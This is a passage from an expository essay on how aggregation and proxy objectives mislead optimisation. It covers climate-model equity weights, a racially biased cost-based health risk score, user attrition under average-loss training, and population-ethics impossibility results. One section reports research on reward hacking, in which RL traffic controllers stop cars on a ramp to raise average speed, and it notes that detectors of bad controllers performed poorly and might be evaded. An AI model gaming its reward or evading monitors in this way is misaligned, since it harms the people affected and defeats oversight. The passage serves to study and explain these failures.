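Some modellers defend the weights differently, saying that they have no ethical meaning and only help the computer find the outcome a market would reach. In that case the result is a forecast of a market with an efficient carbon price, and calling it the best policy requires a separate argument. RICE's weights may also fail to find the market outcome. Lang cites 2021 work by David Anthoff, Francis Dennig and Johannes Emmerling, who showed that weights that change from period to period, as RICE's do, distort the choice between present and future. The outcome is then inefficient, meaning that some people could gain without anyone losing.

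### When equal weights raise the carbon price

A worldwide carbon price makes poor regions pay for abatement. Under equal weights, both that cost and the benefits of abatement to those regions count more heavily, so caring more about poor regions does not necessarily call for a higher price.

The two regions from before show how this works. Suppose one more tonne of abatement prevents 20 dollars of damage in total, and each region does half of any extra abatement. The Negishi price is then 20 dollars a tonne. With equal weights and logarithmic utility, a dollar counts 25 times as much in the poor region, so the best price p balances costs and benefits when

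(p/2)·1 + (p/2)·25 = (damage prevented in the rich region)·1 + (damage prevented in the poor region)·25.

If we ignore the small effect of the policy on consumption, the answer depends on where the damage would have occurred.

| Damage prevented, rich region | Damage prevented, poor region | Negishi price | Price with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $5 | $20 | $10.80 |
| $10 | $10 | $20 | $20 |
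| $5 | $15 | $20 | $29.20 |

The poor region pays half the cost in every row. Equal weights raise the price only when that region gets more than half of the benefit.

Lang proves the general condition for two regions. Let D_S and D_N be the damage that an extra tonne of abatement prevents in the poor and the rich region, and let k_S and k_N be the slopes of their abatement cost curves, or how quickly the cost of the next tonne rises. A region with a steep curve adds little abatement when the price goes up and so bears little of the extra cost. With a single world price, equal weights give a higher price than Negishi weights if and only if

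D_S / D_N > k_N / k_S.

This is also exactly the condition under which the poor region would itself choose a higher world price than the rich region would.

Growth also matters, because abatement comes first and most of the damage comes later. Faster population growth in the poor region favours a higher price under equal weights, since more people will suffer the damage. Faster growth in its income per person generally has the opposite effect, because the victims will be less poor by then. If prices can differ between regions, the rich region's price is always above the Negishi price and the poor region's is always below it. Whether total emissions fall depends on the same damages and slopes, but a wide gap in consumption makes a fall more likely.

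In RICE, the increase in the world price comes almost entirely from Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. Africa's preferred world price for 2025 is 64 dollars, compared with 30 for the United States and 7 for Russia. When Lang set Africa's weight to zero and left the others equal, the price path was nearly the same as with Negishi weights. Giving Africa the damage curve of the United States also brought peak warming back to 3.00°C. The direction of the result therefore depends on one region's estimated damages in one model, and Lang recommends repeating the analysis with other models. The time discount has a much larger effect on the price than the regional weights do. Lowering the pure time preference to 0.1 per cent raises the Negishi price from 25 to about 100 dollars and the equal-weight price from 29 to 121.

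### Equity weights in the social cost of carbon

Governments often use a single number from these models, the social cost of carbon, which is the damage from one more tonne of emissions expressed in money. To count poor people's losses more heavily, an analyst can multiply the damage in each region by an equity weight,

(c_ref / c_r)^η,

where c_r is consumption per person in the affected region and c_ref is consumption per person in a reference region whose dollars serve as the unit. Setting η to zero brings back the unadjusted sum.

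The equity-weighted cost varies greatly with the choice of reference region. If a tonne does 10 dollars of damage today in each of our two regions and η is 1, the unadjusted cost is 20 dollars. The equity-weighted cost is 260 in the rich region's dollars and 10.40 in the poor region's, and both figures represent the same loss of welfare. A measure that costs 100 dollars a tonne is therefore worthwhile if the rich pay for it but not if the poor do. An analyst who used the figure of 260 in both cases would approve the measure even when the poor pay, though it would then hurt them far more than it helped anyone.

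*Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017) avoids the error by making the unit depend on who pays. When several regions share the cost, the unit is a blend of those regions' marginal utilities. If our two regions have equal populations and pay in proportion to their consumption, the equity-weighted cost is about 135 dollars.

The weights also depend on the exponent, η. Anthoff and Emmerling (2016), in *Inequality and the Social Cost of Carbon*, put income per person in 2014 at 51,011 dollars in the United States and 3,570 in Africa, adjusted for purchasing power. At those incomes, a dollar of damage in Africa counts about 6 times as much as a dollar of damage in the United States if η is 0.7, 14 times as much if it is 1 and 54 times as much if it is 1.5. In the standard formula, η also sets how much damage is discounted when future people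 are richer, so raising it to help today's poor reduces the weight on damage to later generations. Anthoff and Emmerling split η into separate parameters for inequality between regions and inequality over time, which studies of people's behaviour suggest are quite different. Their central estimate of the social cost of carbon, measured in US dollars, was about 2.5 times the estimate without equity weights.

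Adler and colleagues also tried a prioritarian objective and removed the pure time discount. At their central settings, the social cost of carbon was higher than under the usual discounted sum of utilities. Removing the discount tends to raise this cost. Giving priority to the worse-off can lower it, because people who pay for abatement today are often poorer than those who benefit later.

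## Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

Critics of RICE can find its regional weights in the formula and argue about them, but a group weight is harder to find when it comes from the choice of what to measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial health risk score that did not use race as an input. It still gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients.

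### What the score was for

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets them. Ideally they would go to the patients who would benefit most, but each patient's benefit is hard to estimate. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so they use the software to predict need, which is simpler. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

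The product in the study gave each patient a risk score, which was the patient's predicted total medical spending in the following year. It based this prediction on a year of insurance claims, including the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, treatments and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. Enrolling the highest-scoring patients first maximises the total predicted spending of the people enrolled, so predicted spending was in effect the program's reward function.

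Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, claims data record costs well, and one aim of the program was to save money. Predicting cost was also normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues examined the records of primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of about 26 per cent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.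 The gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30 per cent difference in the risk of death, based on earlier long-term studies.

To see how this affected access to the program, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients identified for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

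The second figure shows how large the disparity was, but it is a poor forecast of what a better score would achieve. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, and those records would not exist when the score was calculated. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a healthy White patient never lost a place to a sicker White one.

### Why accurate predictions did not prevent it

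The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059 respectively. Anyone who compared the predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Spending understated how sick Black patients were. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on possible reasons, such as difficulty getting to appointments or leaving work, doctors' attitudes towards Black patients, and distrust of the health system. A more accurate model would not have helped, because even a perfect forecast of spending would reproduce the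 gap.

The gap is easy to miss in simple averages of cost. Black patients in the sample cost 12 per cent more than White patients on average ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58 per cent more active chronic conditions (1.90 against 1.20).

### The implied weight

Suppose a unit of need produces 1.0 units of spending in group A and 0.8 in group B. The score for a person with need n is then

score = k · n, with k = 1.0 in group A and k = 0.8 in group B.

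A person in group A reaches a threshold T when n = T, but a person in group B reaches it only when n = T / 0.8 = 1.25T, so people in group B must be 25 per cent sicker to get the same score. Measuring need perfectly and then multiplying group B's need by 0.8 would produce the same ranking, and few people would defend that rule if they saw it written down.

A slightly lower implied weight can exclude many people when the threshold is high, because few patients are far above it. Suppose groups A and B have the same distribution of need, but group B's need is discounted by 20 per cent. Suppose also that the distribution is exponential, meaning that the number of people falls by the same fraction with each further unit of need. If 3 per cent of group A clears the threshold, the share of group B that clears it is 0.03 to the power of 1.25, or about 1.2 per cent, so the discount cuts group B's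 places by more than half.

The 0.8 weight is close to what the study found. At the 97th percentile, a White patient with 3.8 conditions got the same score as a Black patient with 4.8, a ratio of 0.79. A single weight is still a simplification, because the spending gap may not be the same proportion at every level of illness. Goodhart's law doesn't explain the fault, because the ranking could be wrong even if nobody pushed spending up.

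### Comparing groups at equal scores

The test that exposed the problem needs a second measure that is closer to the true objective than the prediction target is. The auditor groups patients by score, then checks whether Black and White patients with the same score have the same average on that measure. In symbols, the score R passes for an outcome Y if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

at every level of R, where E[Y | …] is the average of Y among the patients described after the bar.

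Obermeyer and colleagues ran this test on both cost and health. The score roughly passed on cost but failed on health, so the fault was in the choice of target. If it had failed on cost, the model might instead have fitted one group badly, perhaps because it had too little data on them. The researchers also had to check that the program had not greatly changed the health measures. The score was used to decide who got help, so effective help could have made high-scoring patients look healthier than they would have been without it.

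An auditor can do all this without seeing the model's code. An article from Brookings, a US think tank, recommends such audits to regulators partly because they protect trade secrets. But the auditor needs health and race data linked to the scores, which a hospital or insurer is more likely to have than an outsider.

### Changing the prediction target

The researchers next trained three models of their own in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

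| Model's target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The group then accounted for a smaller share of total costs, but its share of avoidable costs barely fell, from 18.7 to 18.2 per cent. This matters for the argument that the algorithm should predict cost because the program should save money. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, such programs work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and home help. A manager who cared only about savings would therefore have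 good reason to predict avoidable costs, which also selects more Black patients than predicting total costs does.

Doctors' review did little to correct for the score's bad target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the hospital's actual enrolment rates for those scores, would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9 per cent. Doctors may have had other things to consider, including eligibility rules that the simulation left out.

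### The manufacturer's response

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

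This shows that developers can fix much of the problem without a new statistical method. The figure comes from an early experiment, and it is weaker evidence about need in general, since the test counted chronic conditions and the new index was designed to take health into account. The researchers began an unpaid collaboration with the company, hoping to put a better version into use.

The paper did not name the product, but New York regulators soon identified it as Impact Pro in a letter that called its results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. In October 2019 they told UnitedHealth Group to show that there was no problem with the product or stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum, the UnitedHealth business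 that developed Impact Pro, had already reproduced the finding. It still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harms from AI.

*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that, in the Obermeyer study, a better target doesn't remove the cause of the disparity. The corrected score estimates each person's need more accurately, but it doesn't change the unequal spending that distorted the original score. It could still direct some extra care to people who had been getting too little.

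### Would ordinary validation have caught it?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. They also warn that an algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can spread racial bias on a larger scale. In the hospital case, the bias is hard to detect because developers normally test a model on new data that record the same target. If spending understates Black patients' needs in both the training data and the test data, the predictions will match the recorded outcomes.

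Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) say in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a conventional validity assessment would have approved the cost measure, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. They propose that reviewers ask, before anyone trains a model, whether the proxy tracks the intended quantity in every population the model will serve, and whether it might reflect access to care instead.

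The argument is convincing about checks of predictive accuracy, which this score passed. It is less convincing about construct validity, which is whether a measure captures what it claims to measure. If the developers had stated that the score was meant to measure need, a proper check across groups would have looked much like the test that Obermeyer and colleagues ran. The usual evaluations instead tested how well the score predicted cost.

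Adebamowo and colleagues also say that a fairness adjustment made after the choice of proxy cannot correct the error. That is true if the adjustment only equalises how well the model predicts cost. But in the example with two groups, dividing group B's scores by 0.8 would restore the right ranking. Finding the 0.8 would require measuring need in both groups, and it would usually be simpler to train on that measure directly. The adjustment would also not help people outside group B who get less care than they need for other reasons, such as living far from a clinic.

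### When an extra input makes the score worse

Developers may have no good measure of need to train on, but they can still choose the model's inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the usual advice to include every available input can fail when the target is a proxy. The reason usually given for that advice is that a model can learn to ignore inputs that don't help.

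Their rule concerns a candidate input Z and a model that already uses inputs X. If, among people with the same X, Z is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the other way round, the developer should leave Z out. The proof compares the average squared error in predicting the true outcome with and without Z:

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C.

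Here, among people with the same X, V is how much Z makes the predictions vary, and C is the covariance between those predictions and the true outcome. V is never negative, so if C is negative because Z moves the predictions in the wrong direction, the right-hand side is positive and adding Z makes the errors larger. The rule for a single input assumes that Z enters the prediction linearly.

The equation also implies that the opposite-signs rule is conservative, because an input can be positively related to both outcomes and still make the predictions worse. Z does harm whenever C is less than half of V. For a linear input of this kind, this happens when its covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the proxy, provided that both outcomes are on the same scale. The model then relies on the input too heavily.

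Policing is the clearest example of opposite signs. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. They are less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will give them a higher score because of their neighbourhood.

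Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data that the original researchers had released. They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 128 inputs describing current health, and the other added 22 inputs on past spending and demographics, including race. The smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places in the program. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending helps a cost model distinguish between equally sick patients who get different amounts of care, a difference that a measure of need should ignore. The comparison removed all 22 extra inputs together, so it doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse.

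The rule is hard to apply with confidence because it depends on a correlation with the true outcome, which developers usually can't observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group of people, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. They also show that extra inputs generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. Whether to include an input therefore depends on how the proxy's errors arise.

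### Looking for a bad target in a small sample

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that could flag a bad target before anyone trains the full model. For each group, AEquity trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it, on samples of increasing size. It tracks how the reconstruction error falls and uses the shape of that curve to estimate how many examples are needed to learn what the group looks like. It reports this number as a logarithm to base 2.

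To compare targets, the researchers calculate the value separately for the Black and White patients whom each target labels high-risk. A large difference suggests that the target selects different kinds of patients in the two groups. They tried this on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 people from the hospital cost data. With total cost as the target, the difference was 0.47, meaning one group needed about 39 per cent more examples than the other. With active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AEquity therefore led to the same choice of target as the original study, using only 3 per cent of the available data.

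This was a fairly easy test, because earlier work had already shown which target was better. A difference in how hard two groups are to learn is only indirect evidence of unequal need, since it might reflect differences in age or mix of illnesses. A target that overlooked the same serious illness in both groups could also pass. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that AEquity cannot identify the cause of a difference unless the data contain information about that cause, and that a developer who finds a distorted target will need new, trustworthy labels. The method looks most useful for deciding which of several candidate targets to check more closely.

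### Limits of the evidence

The detailed results come from one hospital and one algorithm. The manufacturer's replication makes a fluke unlikely, but it covered the same product and only commercially insured patients. Other products also predict cost, so the same mechanism could easily affect them. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team's work with dozens of organisations found biased algorithms throughout the health system, but organisations that ask for help with bias may not be typical.

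The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for medical need. A simple count gives arthritis the same weight as heart failure and includes only illnesses that a doctor has recorded. Adebamowo and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues on data in which untested patients are labelled as healthy. Black patients in the hospital sample had 4.31 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.94 for White patients, so doctors may have had fewer chances to diagnose them. If so, the study understated the gap in health. A score trained on recorded conditions would then still give Black patients an implied weight below 1, though probably closer to 1 than the cost score did. Laboratory results depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they exist only for people who had the tests.

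Medical need is itself a stand-in for benefit. An extra nurse may do little for a very sick patient but keep a less sick one out of the hospital. The study tested how well the score identified sick people, but not whether they gain the most from the program. Testing that would require comparing similar patients with and without the program, ideally with some places assigned at random.

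## Averages that improve when some people are held back or leave

The hospital score was wrong because spending understated some patients' needs, but an average can rank outcomes badly even when every measurement is accurate. Small gains for many people can outweigh a severe loss for one, and people who do badly can drop out of the calculation.

### Stopping one car to speed up the rest

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated highway that cars join from an on-ramp. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, going as fast as they can but slowing when they get too close to the car in front. A controller trained by reinforcement learning sets the acceleration of the few others. It receives only the positions and speeds of its own cars and their immediate neighbours. The researchers wanted short commutes without much acceleration.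 In one version of the reward, they replaced commute time with average speed, which seems like nearly the same measure.

Small controllers let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger controllers stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway cars no longer had to make room. This raised the average speed, even though the passengers on the ramp were not moving.

The stopped cars still seem to have counted in the average. Pan and colleagues do not list which cars it includes, but they explain the result by saying that highway cars greatly outnumber those on the ramp, which would hardly matter if the ramp cars were left out. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reused the simulation in *Correlated Proxies* and describe the proxy as the average over all cars. So the fault is that a stopped car lowers the average too little. With 19 cars on the highway and one on the ramp,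 for example, the ramp car counts for only one-twentieth of the average.

| | Ramp car merges | Ramp car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 19 highway cars | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 18 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed of all 20 cars | 18 m/s | 19 m/s |
| Average speed without the ramp car | 18 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Average time to travel 1 km | 56 seconds | no limit |

Stopping the ramp car lowers its speed by 18 metres per second and raises the speed of each of the other 19 cars by 2. However long the car stands there, it can't lower the average speed by more than its own share, but its journey time keeps growing. Over a fixed distance, the average journey time is proportional to the average of 1/speed, so ranking outcomes by journey time is the same as ranking them by the harmonic mean of the speeds, which is the power mean with p = −1. Replacing commute time with average speed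 in effect changed p from −1 to 1, so a single very low speed has little influence.

Leaving cars out of the average can make this worse. Pan and colleagues also tried a reward that measured speed only near the merge, and larger controllers again switched abruptly to behaviour with a poor true reward. Under such a reward, a car held outside the measured stretch would not count, and in the example the gain from stopping it would double. Averaging commute time only over completed trips has a similar weakness, because it leaves out any car that never arrives.

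### Model size and the attempt at an alarm

Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in their controllers by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulation. In the merging case, the behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size, so tests on smaller controllers would have given little warning. When the researchers let the traffic controller choose its accelerations more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. They varied the length of training only in an Atari game, where longer training at first improved both rewards and then reduced the true one.

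With the trained controllers, the proxy reward and the commute-time reward were negatively correlated only in the merging case, one of four the researchers tested. But Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation when the controlled cars drove roughly as people do. A designer who checked average speed against commute times in ordinary traffic would therefore have had good reason to accept it as a proxy.

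Pan and colleagues then tried to detect the bad controllers without measuring the true reward. They gave each detector one small controller that people had judged acceptable, and the detector scored every other controller by how differently it would act in the same situations. For the average-speed reward, the three detectors gave a randomly chosen bad controller a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and the best detector for one task was often poor on another. The samples were small, with 23 controllers for the average-speed reward, of which 7 were bad. But the results give no reason to rely on such detectors, especially since a controller might learn to evade them if trained to do so.

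A different repair penalises a controller for entering situations that rarely occur in ordinary driving, such as a car standing indefinitely on a ramp. In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, human-like driving had a true score of about −2,280, and a controller trained on the proxy alone scored −57,380. With the best penalty strength among those tried, the score was −1,150, close to the −930 of a controller trained on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody can use the true reward to choose the penalty strength if they can't measure that reward. They instead train the controller against the least favourable reward that still correlates with the proxy to a given degree, which someone has to guess. They report better worst-case scores on the same traffic problem.

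### When badly served users leave

Unlike a stopped car, a user who leaves a service drops out of the average. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues studied services whose dissatisfied users leave. Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where the loss measures how badly the model serves each user. A small group has little influence on that average, so it tends to get worse service. If some of its members then leave, the next model learns from data in which the group is even smaller.

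For each group, the process is

users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers,

where the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises. Suppose a service has one setting, θ, between 0, which suits group A perfectly, and 1, which suits group B. A's loss is θ² and B's is (1 − θ)². In each round a fraction of the group equal to its loss leaves, and 100 new people join each group. The setting that minimises the average loss is simply B's share of the users. The service starts with 600 users in A and 400 in B.

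| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Setting θ | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 604 | 356 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 621 | 315 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 651 | 276 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 693 | 240 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 747 | 208 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

In round 0 the service loses 144 of B's 400 users and replaces only 100. B's share of users shrinks, which moves the setting towards A and drives out a larger fraction of B in the next round. A developer who watched only the average loss would see it improve every round. Eventually B would consist of little more than each round's newcomers.

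If the two groups start with exactly 400 users each, the setting stays at 0.5 and nothing changes, but any small imbalance grows by about a quarter per round at first. Hashimoto and colleagues prove more generally that an equal starting point is unstable when improving the service for one group worsens it enough for another, compared with how strongly users react. In their simulation, two groups of the same size began with similar accuracy, but in most runs one shrank and its accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

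Choosing θ = 0.5 in every round minimises the loss of the worse-off group. Each group then has a loss of 0.25, a quarter of its members leave, and its size converges to 400. The average loss in round 0 is only 0.01 higher than before.

In this example, counting the people who left would not lead a developer to prefer the equal setting, θ = 0.5. If everyone who has left counts with a loss of 1, the average loss over all 2,000 people who ever joined is about 0.60 after five rounds of minimising the average, so the apparent improvement disappears. But with θ fixed at 0.5 the figure is higher, at 0.68, because serving A very well keeps more people in total than serving both groups moderately. To prefer the equal setting, a developer has to judge that B's loss should weigh more heavily, as it does when the aggregation rule is a minimum.

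### Minimising the worst loss without knowing the groups

Many services don't know which group a user belongs to, so they can't compute the worst group's loss. Hashimoto and colleagues avoid this problem with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which trains a model for the worst of many possible reweightings of its data. The developer chooses only α, the smallest protected group's share of users.

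The method relies on a simple fact. To turn the whole data set into the data of one group with share α, no example's weight has to rise by more than a factor of 1/α. DRO considers every reweighting within a certain distance of the original data, where the distance is the average of (weight − 1)² and the radius is

r = (1/α − 1)².

Every group of at least that size lies within the radius, so its loss can't exceed the worst loss that DRO finds. Lowering that worst loss therefore lowers an upper bound on every such group's loss, including groups that nobody has identified. For α = 0.2 the radius is 16, but a radius of 1/α − 1, or 4, would cover every group of that size, so the method is more conservative than it has to be.

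In practice, training against the worst reweighting uses a threshold η. It ignores users whose loss is below η and squares the excess over η for everyone else. If η is 0.5, a user with a loss of 0.3 adds nothing, one with 0.6 adds 0.01 and one with 0.9 adds 0.16.

The ceiling is close to the worst group's actual loss when the members of a group have similar losses. It can be far too high when a group does well on average but includes a few people with very high losses, and DRO may then optimize for a group that needed no help.

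In the simulation where ordinary training became unfair, DRO kept accuracy at about 80 per cent. When the minority made up 1 per cent of users, its accuracy was still 75 per cent.

### The typing experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people, using an autocomplete system that suggested the next word. They trained ten versions on 366,361 tweets, half with DRO and half by minimising average loss, and varied the proportion of tweets in African-American English from 10 to 90 per cent. Each of 1,000 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk retyped ten tweets, either all in African-American English or all in Standard American English. Participants then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system.

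The researchers put these answers into their equation to simulate what would happen over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight decrease for the majority. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, probably because people valued good suggestions for slang more than for common words.

This is useful evidence that the word model's loss is related to what users want. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the experiment did not observe users leaving over several rounds. The researchers also assigned participants tweets to retype, regardless of the participants' own dialects.

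### What the remedy costs

DRO gives most weight to the examples with the highest losses, which can include mislabelled examples and outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could create data that looks like a badly served minority. *Contextures* (2025) tested this sensitivity on COMPAS, a data set about people charged with crimes. Two DRO methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst group, which they were meant to help. Removing suspected outliers made a large difference, and a variant designed to resist outliers performed better and was more stable. Such a variant needs some way to tell noise from a small group that is badly served, because both can have high losses.

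Choosing α involves a similar trade-off. If α is 0.2, a group of 10 per cent has no guarantee. If α is 0.01, the radius grows from 16 to 9,801, and a few unusual examples can dominate training. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) also finds that the radius needed to cover a given range of demographic changes depends on the group proportions in the training data, and a developer without demographic records may not know those proportions.

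When group labels exist, a developer can use group DRO, which computes each named group's loss and gives more weight to the groups doing worst. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compared the methods on predicting income, with six groups defined by race and income and a shift in education between training and testing. Ordinary training was 8 per cent accurate on its worst group. Plain DRO was close to zero at every setting tried, while group DRO reached 56 per cent. Much of the benefit here seems to come from knowing the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues had advised against using their method for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the high-loss groups it finds may not be the ones known to suffer discrimination.

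*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs group labels for all the training and validation data. Even with those labels, it can still produce a classifier about as biased as one from ordinary training. A low loss on a small group's training examples doesn't guarantee good results on new ones. One correction adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer picks. With C = 1, this adds 0.2 for a group of 25 and 0.02 for a group of 2,500, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

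With very little data, the weights can also collapse onto a single difficult group. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes this happening with medical scans, where one group, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training examples. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the group weights towards equality. Raising the worst group's accuracy does not necessarily narrow the gaps between groups, although the survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites some studies in which it did.

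### Total or average when the population can change

People who leave an autocomplete service still exist, so a developer can keep counting them. But some decisions affect who exists. For example, a system that allocates doctors' time influences how long patients live and whether they have children. Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that systems making high-stakes decisions of this kind should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

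An objective function for populations of varying size ranks any two outcomes, and its rankings never go in a circle. Philosophers have proved that no such ranking can satisfy all the conditions on certain short lists, even though most people would want to keep each condition. Any such function must therefore violate at least one condition on each list, and there is no consensus on which to give up.

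Total and average well-being fail in different ways. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 20. The total ranks a thousand people at 0.3 above them, because 300 is more than 200. Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. The average avoids it, but ranks adding one person in torment at −20 to the original ten above adding a hundred people with good lives at 15. The tormented person lowers the average to about 16.4, whereas the hundred lower it to about 15.5.

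The simplest theorem that Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius shows that a cleverer formula can't satisfy everyone either. The table applies the theorem's four conditions to four populations. The million stands for whatever number the second condition requires.

| Comparison | Condition behind it |
|---|---|
| Ten people at 101 plus a million at 1 are at least as good as ten people at 100 | Adding lives worth living while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse |
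| 1,000,010 people at 2 are at least as good as ten at 101 plus a million at 1 | Equality at a lower level can make up for a loss to a few if enough others gain |
| 1,000,010 people at 3 are better than the same number at 2 | An equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off |
| Ten people at 100 are at least as good as 1,000,010 at 3 | Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living |

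Read from bottom to top, the comparisons lead from ten people at 100 back to the same ten people, with one strict improvement along the way, so this outcome would have to be better than itself. The total avoids this contradiction because it violates the last condition, and the average and the minimum avoid it because they violate the first.

### Replies to the theorem

One objection Eckersley considers is that present systems may make only small changes to the world, so the theorem might matter only for much more powerful ones. He answers that agencies and hospitals already make such trade-offs with simple measures, and that many small decisions can add up to a violation. He is right about medical allocation, but his answer does not apply to the merging road, where the controller has no influence on who is born.

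Having a system learn its objective from people's judgements doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, and people's comparisons may themselves contain the circle. Mixing the total and the average doesn't help either. For N people, the total plus k times the average equals the average multiplied by (N + k). If k equals today's population, both parts count equally now, but with a hundred times as many people the average would supply only about 1 per cent of the score.

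Some philosophers accept one of the unwelcome results. Michael Huemer, for instance, defends the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a disputed answer into a system at present. He would rather leave some comparisons undecided or attach probabilities to them. Leaving only one comparison in the circle undecided isn't enough, because its answer would follow from the others. If the system uses probabilities, at least one condition in a circle of n comparisons must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25 per cent for the four comparisons above.

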